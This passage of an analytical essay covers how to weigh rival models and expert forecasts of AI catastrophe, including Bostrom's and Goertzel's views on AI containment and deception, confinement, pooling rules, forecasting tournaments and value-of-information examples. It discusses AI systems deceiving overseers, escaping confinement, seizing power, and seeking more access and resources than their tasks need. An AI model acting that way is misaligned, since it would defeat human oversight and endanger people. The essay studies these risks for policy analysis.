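|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions; neither man supplied them. The two figures for containment are close because noticing an AI's bad values is only one part of containing it.

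The weights are Baum and colleagues' own opinion of who is right. They favoured Goertzel on containment partly because AI systems could already recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. They made that judgement in 2017, so anyone using the model now should reconsider the weight. They favoured Bostrom on the last condition because they saw no reason for AIs with different designs and experiences to end up with the same values.

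Baum and colleagues then took a weighted average of the two experts' figures at each step. For containment, the average is a tenth of Bostrom's 0.6 plus nine tenths of Goertzel's 0.5, or 0.51. The other two averages are 0.55 and 0.905, and multiplying all three gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.25.

With equal weights on the two experts at every step, the three averages are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.725, and the product is 0.26.

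### Mixing steps and mixing models

Another way to give the experts equal weight is to average their totals. The average of 0.513 and 0.100 is about 0.31, five percentage points more than Baum and colleagues got by mixing step by step.

Mixing step by step is like tossing a new coin at each step to decide which expert is right about it. Bostrom is then right about all three steps only one time in eight, and so is Goertzel. In the other six cases, the world is a mixture that neither of them described. This method assumes that an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. Averaging the totals is like tossing one coin for the whole dispute. If Bostrom were right about deception, an observer might well trust him more on goals, for instance because both questions depend on how alien an AI's thinking would be. The answer would then lie between 0.26 and 0.31.

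This hardly matters with the uneven weights that Baum and colleagues preferred, because the total would rise only from 25% to 26% even if the answers to the three questions were as closely linked as those weights allow. It matters much more in a long chain when the experts disagree widely. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps 90% and another gives each of them 40%. Their totals are 53% and 0.4%, which average 27%, but averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying gives less than 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if their model is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole, so they would have good reason to object to the lower figure.

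Another drawback of using one tree for both views is that it can leave out a path to catastrophe that one of them implies. Goertzel's idea about shared values could also work in reverse, since an AI that started with good values might drift towards bad ones. Baum and colleagues mention this possibility, but their tree has no path for it, because it allows a catastrophe only if people failed to give the AI safe goals in the first place. An analyst who fits two theories into one tree should check for such omissions.

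Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they had no justification for setting the probabilities of three of the conditions to 1. They think the second condition is much less likely, so 25% is probably too high. They made the other estimates with little effort, and some could be off by several orders of magnitude. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, one very low figure would make the total very low. The estimates also depend on the design of the AI and on how hard people try to make it safe. Both experts could also be wrong, in which case the risk could take "virtually any value".

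### How strongly to confine an AI

The most useful part of the paper for a decision maker is about confinement, keeping an AI in a closed environment so that it can't exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. Strong confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also cut the AI off from the people and data it would learn human values from, making its goals less safe. Bostrom favours strong confinement, and has proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated. Goertzel thinks an open project would be safer, because an AI that interacts with many people is less likely to go astray.

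Baum and colleagues find that the best strength of confinement depends on the balance between these two effects, but they don't estimate the size of either. They suggest that confinement would look better if developers could put a rich record of human decisions and ethical thought inside the closed environment.

Their figures still show why the two experts might disagree. On Bostrom's numbers, people already have a 90% chance of failing to give the AI safe goals. Confinement can raise that to 100% at most, so it lowers the total risk if it cuts the chance of containment failure by more than a tenth. On Goertzel's numbers, the chance of failing on goals is only 40%, so confinement could raise it much more. If confinement halved the chance of containment failure but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 90%, the total risk would rise slightly, from 10% to about 11%.

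So it could be worth finding out how well a confined AI learns human values, even for someone who can't decide between Bostrom and Goertzel. The overall figure of 25% doesn't show this.

### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty about the outcome

The MTAIR team first mapped the debate without numbers, then built a quantitative model and described it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model is based on Carlsmith's argument. Users can enter their own probabilities for his six steps or choose those of the experts who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy.

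The reviewers' answers varied so much that the team thought no single combined probability would be credible. They therefore kept two kinds of uncertainty apart. A reviewer who puts the risk at 10% is uncertain about the outcome, but reviewers also disagree about the probability, and the next might say 1% or 30%. The team described this disagreement with a second distribution, over the probabilities that experts might give. To get it, they fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers for each step and carried the spread through when multiplying the steps' probabilities. In one version, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

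Adding this spread can lower the median risk without changing the average. Starting from Carlsmith's own 5%, the median falls to about 0.75% as the spread grows, so being less sure can seem to make the world safer. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two steps a 50% chance, the total is 25%. If she then decides that each figure is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the total becomes 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The median drops to 9%, but the average is still 25%.

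The MTAIR team explains that the apparent safety is an illusion, because expected loss depends on the average. If they had instead listed the things that must go right for people to survive, more spread would have made catastrophe look more likely. The average stays the same only if the uncertainties about different steps are unrelated. The team says they probably aren't, but the model treats them as unrelated, which is also the assumption in mixing step by step.

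The spread of expert estimates affects the value of information. If all experts put the risk at 11%, or if half say 2% and half say 20%, the average is 11% and the best choice today is the same. But in the second case, evidence that showed which half was right could move the estimate a long way and might change the decision. The spread adds this value only if such evidence can exist. If the experts differ because some are gloomier than others, no study will narrow the spread, however wide it is.

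The model is less informative about structural uncertainty. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and their totals are blank in the model. The spread of totals therefore leaves out some of those who disagreed most deeply. The team wanted to treat several conflicting models as competing experts, but Carlsmith's is the only detailed one they had included.

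The team did add some "outside views", which judge AI risk by comparison with other cases, such as how past predictions of extinction or of transformative technology turned out. Users decide how much weight these get relative to Carlsmith's model. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weight, more than the default setting. The team sees the outside views partly as a correction for whatever the detailed model missed, but these views only adjust the probability of catastrophe. A poor record of past predictions is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't show whether a licence or a confined AI would help.

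### When the right model may not be on the list

Baum and colleagues assumed that one of their two experts was right about each step. Yao and colleagues separate such cases from others using a distinction the statisticians Bernardo and Smith drew in 1994. A list of models is closed if it includes the true model, even if nobody knows which one that is. It is open if people know the true model isn't on the list but can't write it down. In an intermediate case, they have the true model in mind but leave it off the list because it is too unwieldy.

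Statisticians don't fully agree on where to draw these lines. According to *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024), a list is open only if nobody can form any idea of the process that produced the data. This is a real possibility for AI catastrophe.

Ordinary averaging treats the list of models as complete, because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the owner of the damp ceiling considers only the tile and the pipe, but the real cause is condensation. The patch keeps growing through two dry weeks, which is strong evidence against the tile, so nearly all the weight moves to the pipe and she calls a plumber. More evidence may not correct the mistake. As Yao and colleagues explain, if the true model is missing, ordinary averaging eventually puts all the weight on whichever listed model is closest to the truth. The weights alone can't distinguish this from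 having found the true model.

*Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) argues that in practice the list of models is almost always open. If so, giving the listed models probabilities that add up to 1 seems inconsistent. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges this objection but still assigns probabilities this way.

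One solution is to change what the weights mean. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, compared ten models of whether implanted defibrillators were worth their cost. They thought the true process was too complex for any of the ten to be right, so they weighted each model by the chance that, of the ten, it would best predict the results of a repeat study. Under the model with the most weight, 66%, the implants had a 6% chance of being worth their cost. Under the original model the chance was 67%, and the weighted average was 23%.

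For AI catastrophe too, a model's weight can mean the chance that it is the best of those listed. The losses are then only approximate, because the best model on a poor list may still be badly wrong about what a policy would do. Judging which model predicts best is also much harder when the outcome has never happened.

In *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (2012), Strong, Oakley and Chilcott doubt that averaging models can work even in medicine, because it needs a complete set of plausible models and the data usually test only parts of each one. They prefer to take a single model and estimate how large its errors might be.

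### The catch-all model

Another way to deal with an open list is to add a catch-all model, which stands for "none of the models listed is right". Giving it a weight of 20% leaves 80% for the others, and the analysis no longer assumes that someone has already thought of the right model. If an analyst in 2017 had listed only Bostrom's and Goertzel's views, gradual disempowerment would have fallen under the catch-all. Her estimates for alignment research would have been of little use in that scenario, because aligned systems can still replace people.

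To use the catch-all like any other model, the analyst has to give it a weight and also say how probable each piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true, which is harder. A damp patch that grows in dry weather and then appears in two more rooms doesn't fit either a tile or a pipe as the cause, so the owner should give more weight to causes she hasn't thought of. But she can't calculate how much more, because that depends on how often unknown causes produce such patches.

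The analyst also needs a loss for each action, so she has to say how the licence would affect a danger nobody has described. If she assumes it would make no difference, the catch-all doesn't affect the choice, and giving it a weight of 20% cuts the value of learning which model is right by a fifth, from about 0.67 percentage points to 0.53. That is still an assumption about something unknown, even though it looks cautious. A licence might give a government the staff and records to handle a surprise, or it might keep the staff busy watching for the wrong thing.

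A better method is to ask how much the licence would have to raise the risk under the catch-all to change the decision. Under the three listed models, the licence lowers the risk by two percentage points on average. With a weight of 20% on the catch-all, it is still the better choice unless it would raise the risk under the catch-all by more than eight points. With a weight of 50%, that threshold falls to two points. The government can consider whether an increase that large is believable without having to describe the missing model.

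This helps with the choice but much less with the value of information. When the walker learns that it will rain, she knows to take an umbrella. But if the government learned that all three of its models were wrong, it still wouldn't know whether to adopt the licence until someone came up with a better model.

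## Weighting the models when there is little data

In the licence example, each of the three models had a weight of one third. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for someone with no reason to favour one model over another. If the models have made checkable predictions, statisticians can set better weights by comparing those predictions with what happened.

### Weights from past observations

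Ordinary model averaging applies Bayes' rule to whole models. The analyst multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the walker with the umbrella has two models of her local weather. The wet model gives an 80% chance of rain every day, and the dry model gives 20%. Over the next 100 days, it rains on 52. Each wet day favors the wet model by 4 to 1, and each dry day favors the dry model by the same ratio, so 48 of the wet days cancel the 48 dry ones. The remaining four wet days give a likelihood ratio of 4⁴, or 256, which raises the weight on the wet model from 50% to 99.6%. The walker would then expect rain on about 80% of days, although it rained on only 52 of the 100.

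Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking, which avoids this. The analyst looks for the weights with which the combined forecast would have predicted the data best:

choose w₁, w₂, … to maximise Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other data, model k)

Here yᵢ is a single observation. Each model predicts it from the other data, so a complicated model can't score better by having been fitted to it. The walker's best combined forecast is a 52% chance of rain, which she gets by giving the wet model 53% of the weight and the dry model 47%.

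This is a much better forecast, but both models are wrong, so 53% isn't the probability that the wet model is right. Stacked weights can help the walker choose an action, but she can't use them to calculate the value of learning which model is right, because that calculation requires probabilities.

Neither method helps much with AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one and, even under a pessimistic model, most years would pass without one. If a model puts the risk at 20%, spread evenly over the next 75 years, each year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.7% under that model. Ten such years would lower its weight against a model with no risk from 50% to about 49%. AI's record so far also does little to shift the weights, because Carlsmith, Kulveit and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor all knew that record when they wrote and fitted their accounts to it, so their models agree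 about much of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk from some events that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a giant asteroid impact in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the frequency of impacts depends on their energy in a regular way. An equivalent calculation for AI would start from the deaths AI has caused so far. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal thinks this would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But it would describe today's AI, while people are worried about AI a few decades from now.

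### Pooling expert judgement

Most weights therefore have to come from people's judgement, and people disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The simplest way to combine the two figures is linear pooling, which averages people's estimates in the same way as model averaging averages the results of models. With equal weights, the answer is about 10%. Logarithmic pooling multiplies odds instead. For a yes-or-no question,

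odds = Πᵢ (oddsᵢ)^wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on group i. With equal weights, the formula gives the geometric mean of the two groups' odds. The concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the sceptical group's are about 1 to 832, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58, a probability of about 1.7%.

A government that would act on a 5% risk would act under one pooling rule but not the other. To lower an estimate from 10% to 1.7%, a study would have to find evidence about six and a half times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. So the choice of pooling rule can easily matter more than any study the government could pay for.

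Choosing a rule is in effect choosing the weights. A linear average comes to 1.7% only if the concerned group gets a weight of 8%. So someone who says both groups are equally likely to be right and then reports 1.7% is contradicting herself.

Logarithmic pooling has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the groups pool their views before or after seeing evidence, provided they agree on its strength. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The concerned group's probability rises from 20% to 71%, and the sceptical group's rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% in either order. Linear pooling gives 53% if they pool first and 36% if they pool afterwards with the same weights. But the concerned group should gain weight, because it thought this evidence more probable than the sceptical group did. If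 its weight rises to 73%, as Bayes' rule requires, linear pooling after the evidence also gives 53%.

The logarithmic rule is less suitable when people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose the concerned group splits its 20% into 19% for takeover and 1% for misuse, while the sceptical group splits its 0.12% into 0.01% for takeover and 0.11% for misuse. Pooling the odds for each path separately and adding the results gives 0.8%, less than half the result of pooling the totals. Linear pooling gives 10% either way. Logarithmic pooling is also very sensitive to tiny numbers. If the sceptical group lowered its total estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the linear average would hardly move, but the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.17%. Few people can say whether they believe the risk is one in 800 or one in 80,000.

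Linear pooling suits rival models better, because a model weight is the probability that the model is right. The logarithmic rule makes more sense for people who share a model and differ only in their guesses about its numbers.

### Forecasting records

An analyst could give more weight to the people who have forecast best so far, rather than weighting everyone equally. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions. Narayanan and Kapoor quote its median estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

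By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

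The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions combined. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives no reason to trust either the worriers or the sceptics more. It does support pooling forecasts, because the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

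An analyst might still count only the AI questions, on which the experts did better. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a similar suggestion in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that if someone is consistently surprised by how fast AI improves, perhaps people shouldn't believe him when he calls it all hype. Such a track record is fair evidence about the pace of progress, which is a large part of the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a very capable system. There are also only four AI questions, and better language models would have helped with all of them. The climate results suggest that experts may simply expect a lot of progress in their own fields, which happened to be correct for AI.

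Records are especially poor at testing forecasts of rare events. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about improbable events, which didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculate that to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

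These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. Researchers could therefore use a tournament to find out who exaggerates small risks in general. But more questions can't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

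### What the expert panel thought in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. They gave one estimate for a scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a scenario in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then. The table gives the median expert's answers.

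| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without a scenario, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The written explanations may be more useful than the medians for weighting models. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before so many people died. This dispute concerns the fifth step in Carlsmith's chain, where people either stop the damage from spreading or fail to. An analyst can't tell from the panel's percentages which side is right, and should ask about the models directly to get model weights.

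The estimates also depend on the wording of the scenarios and the outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the panel's slow scenario described AI with close to human-level general abilities. If so, 2% may be too high for a future in which AI really does stall. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That is far higher than 0.3% by 2030, but "catastrophe" here included any event that cost more than $100 billion, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

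The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), these put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of question, so for now these forecasts have the same weakness as the superforecasters'.

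### The chance that the argument is wrong

Another approach is to judge the argument behind an estimate and not the person who gave it. The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explained how to do this for very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is correct only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

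P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and his co-authors applied this reasoning to the official reassurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth.

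The possibility that an argument is wrong enters the formula much as the catch-all model does, and it changes low estimates most. If a sceptic with a risk of 0.12% allows a 10% chance that her argument fails, and thinks the risk would be 5% in that case, her total rises fivefold to about 0.6%. If someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% allows the same 10% chance of error, the total stays between 4.5% and 6.5%, even if the risk in that case could be anything from zero to 20%. Neither should make this correction if the original estimate already allowed for mistakes.

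Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so any figure for that probability is a guess. But a sceptic who leaves out the second term is also guessing, because omitting it amounts to setting it to zero.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on Carlsmith's six-step argument, the health economist Alex Bates tried to make better use of the disagreement among experts. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions were conditional on someone eventually building AGI and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

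| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The averages multiply to 18.7%. Bates thought this figure hid the most important fact, how widely the answers varied. He therefore picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. He took the method from a paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

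About half the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. Low answers pull a product down more than high answers can push it up, because no probability can be higher than 100%. One very low answer at any step is therefore enough to make the product low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

This doesn't lower the expected risk because, as the MTAIR team explained, expected loss depends on the average, which Bates himself puts at about 15%. The expected risk can't be 1.6%, because about 5% of his simulations gave a risk of 50% or more, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average.

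Readers in the *Dissolving AI Risk* forum discussion argued about which average to use. One asked why Bates had used the geometric mean of probabilities rather than of odds. Another saw good reasons for the odds version but also a reasonable argument for the simple mean. The simple mean is the right one for a decision that depends on expected loss. Bates's other conclusion still holds despite this criticism. If the risk is either very low or very high, a government would want different policies for the two cases, and finding out which it faces would be worth a lot.

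A more serious problem is that Bates takes Carlsmith's structure for granted. He found no other model that gave probabilities for each step, so he could study parameter uncertainty but hardly any structural uncertainty. He tried a four-step version, which gave about the same geometric mean, but it was still a single chain in which every step has to go wrong, and it assumed that people would face only one dangerous AGI. If each of ten systems independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%.

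Bates recognises these limits and says that linked steps would undermine his method. Such links could raise the average, as with Bostrom's and Goertzel's figures. When he asked for the total directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or her own record, and none of these is available for extinction caused by AI. This matters more for governments than for private forecasters, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. For example, a company told to stop releasing its models openly could fairly ask how the government arrived at the 10%.

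They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because they impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Policymakers may not know what to do with the numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Yet if billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development.

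*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 republication of an earlier essay in AI as Normal Technology, says the estimates were no more rigorous than before. It also expresses support for most quantitative forecasting and notes that Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high.

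Hickman replies that people who avoid numbers still have beliefs about the risk, but make them harder to examine. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million. He also sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack carried out with AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, which would lead him to raise his estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

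Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has measured these probabilities, and a government shouldn't present them to the public as measurements. Their objection is much weaker against using numbers to check whether a decision depends on the probabilities.

### Stating the weights and their limits

A contributor to the MTAIR project, whose comments appear on Marcus's newsletter, recommends working out the decision thresholds first, because a probability of catastrophe matters only for particular decisions. The analyst then writes down each model's weight, where it came from, and how far the weight could change before another action became better.

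In the licence example, which uses invented numbers, the government would record a weight of one third for each model and state that it chose these weights because it lacked evidence for any of them. The licence cuts the risk by eight percentage points if the first model is right and raises it by two if the third is right. If the government changes the first model's weight and splits the rest equally between the other two, the licence remains the better choice as long as the first model's weight is above 11%. If it changes the third model's weight in the same way, the licence remains better as long as that weight is below 67%. If the licence also had drawbacks as bad as one percentage point of risk, those limits would become 22% and 50%.

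Suppose two experts give the first model weights of 60% and 2%, which are also invented figures. Linear pooling gives it 31% and logarithmic pooling gives it 15%. If the licence costs nothing, both results are above the limit of 11%, so the government can adopt the licence without settling how to pool the experts' views. With the costs included, the limit of 22% lies between the two results, so the policy depends on the pooling rule. The government should then say which rule it used and why, or work with a range of weights.

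## Calculating what it is worth to learn which model is right

A government usually has several policies to choose from, and each may be best under a different model of AI catastrophe. In an invented example, a government is considering three rival models:

- **A, sudden takeover:** AI systems with the wrong goals seize power before people can stop them.
- **B, gradual loss of control:** AI systems do what their owners ask, but people slowly lose their influence over firms and states.
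- **C, normal technology:** AI spreads slowly, and people keep control of it by ordinary means.

Takeover and gradual loss of control could both happen, so A and B are claims about which would happen first, to keep the models from overlapping. The government gives weights of 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.5 to C.

It can choose strict limits on who may train and use the most powerful systems, stronger institutions that keep people involved in important decisions, or ordinary regulation such as product safety law. The losses run from 0, the best possible outcome, to 100, a certain catastrophe. Each loss combines the remaining danger with the policy's own downsides. All the numbers are illustrative.

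| Policy | Loss under A (0.3) | Loss under B (0.2) | Loss under C (0.5) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 20 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Stronger institutions | 50 | 15 | 10 | 23 |
| Ordinary regulation | 60 | 50 | 0 | 28 |

If the government has to decide now, it should choose strict limits, although they are the worst of the three policies under C, the model it thinks most probable. Ordinary regulation is the best policy under C, but it does so badly under the other two models that it has the highest expected loss.

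If the government could learn which model is right, it would choose strict limits under A, stronger institutions under B and ordinary regulation under C. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 0, or 9. Perfect information is therefore worth 22.5 − 9 = 13.5 points. Learning that A is right adds nothing to this value, because the government would choose strict limits anyway. Learning that B is right would save 30 points with probability 0.2, which contributes 6 points, and learning that C is right would save 15 points with probability 0.5, which contributes 7.5.

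### An imperfect test

Suppose researchers offer to test whether advanced AI systems, given long tasks in a simulated company, try to get more access and resources than the tasks require. The result is positive if the systems do. The government thinks a positive result has a probability of 0.8 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.2 under C. These numbers are also illustrative.

The overall probability of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the new weights. For example, the weight on A after a positive result is 0.24 / 0.4, or 0.6.

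| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Weight on B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Weight on C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Expected loss, strict limits | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Expected loss, stronger institutions | 23 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| Expected loss, ordinary regulation | 28 | 43.5 | 17.7 |

After a positive result, the government should still choose strict limits. After a negative result, it should switch to stronger institutions. The expected loss from strict limits happens to be 22.5 in every column. With the test, the expected loss falls from 22.5 to 0.4 × 22.5 + 0.6 × 15.17, or 18.1. The test is therefore worth 4.4 points, about a third of the value of perfect information.

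All the value comes from the negative result. A positive result is more dramatic because it doubles the weight on A, but it doesn't change the government's choice.

The test can also be wrong. If A is right, the result will still be negative 20% of the time, and the government would then choose stronger institutions and lose 50 points instead of 20. The probability that A is right and the test misses it is 6%, so this mistake loses 1.8 points on average. Switching to stronger institutions gains an average of 4.2 points from cases where B is right and 2 from cases where C is right, so the net gain is again 4.4 points.

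### Adding a hedging option

Suppose the government's advisers design a fourth policy that combines moderate limits on the largest systems with some strengthening of institutions, and that its losses are 22 under A, 17 under B and 8 under C. It is the second-best policy under every model, but its expected loss is only 14. This makes it a hedging option, and the government should choose it if it has to decide now.

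Perfect information would still bring the expected loss down to 9, so it is now worth 5 points instead of 13.5. The test is worth nothing, because the hedging option has the lowest expected loss after either a positive result (17.75) or a negative one (11.5). If B and C kept their relative weights, the government would need a weight of about 87% on A to prefer strict limits, and a positive result raises it only to 60%.

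Yet the hedging option does not change the test's informativeness, meaning how far it is expected to move the government's beliefs. The weight on A still rises from 0.3 to 0.6 or falls to 0.1, and the test still provides about 0.22 bits in Shannon's measure of information. Only its value for the decision changes, falling from 4.4 to zero.

A much weaker test can be worth more. Before the advisers think of the hedging option, strict limits and stronger institutions are almost tied, so a little evidence is enough to change the choice. A test that is positive with probability 0.5 under A and 0.4 under both B and C would move the weight on A only to 0.35 if positive or 0.26 if negative. But a negative result would lead the government to choose stronger institutions, so the test would be worth 0.6 points.

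An experiment that changes many experts' minds may leave every government's best policy unchanged, which matters to anyone deciding which AI research to fund. The experiment could still help settle an argument, but that is a different benefit. In the invented example, the advisers who designed the hedging option lowered the expected loss by 8.5 points, nearly twice as much as the test would have.

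This result depends on the hedging option being as good as its designers think. If its losses were four points higher under every model, the government would again prefer stronger institutions after a negative result, and the test would be worth a little. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about middle positions doesn't rule out a hedging policy, because a government can compromise between policies without compromising between models. But moderate limits could fail to stop a takeover and still hold back useful technology.

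### Which hypothesis to test first

Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, used the same method to help whooping cranes, an endangered North American bird. Conservationists had been releasing captive-bred cranes since 2001 to establish a new migratory population that would breed in Wisconsin. The adults survived well, but by the spring of 2009 they had produced 41 nests with eggs and only one chick that lived long enough to fly.

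At a workshop, experts suggested 34 possible causes and kept the eight they thought most plausible. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight, and the averages became the causes' weights. The refuge's managers designed seven strategies, and ten experts predicted how well each would work under each cause. Runge and colleagues combined the predictions into a score from 0 to 1, based mostly on breeding success, where higher is better, unlike in the AI example.

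The best strategy without further information was to restore the meadows where the cranes feed, with an expected score of 0.590. Knowing the true cause would raise the expected score to 0.707, so perfect information was worth 0.117, an improvement of about 20%.

They then calculated the value of testing each cause separately. They imagined a perfect test that would either confirm the cause or rule it out. If the test ruled the cause out, the other causes would keep their relative weights. The table shows five of the eight causes.

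| Possible cause | Weight | Score for restoring meadows | Best strategy and its score | Share of the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive cranes off their nests | 29.1% | 0.373 | Stop removing eggs, 0.589 | 54% |
| Too little food at the refuge | 22.8% | 0.992 | Restore meadows, 0.992 | Less than 1% |
| Cranes raised by people lack natural experience | 11.9% | 0.429 | Keep people away from nests, 0.485 | 6% |
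| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | 0.363 | Swap in eggs closer to hatching, 0.740 | 32% |
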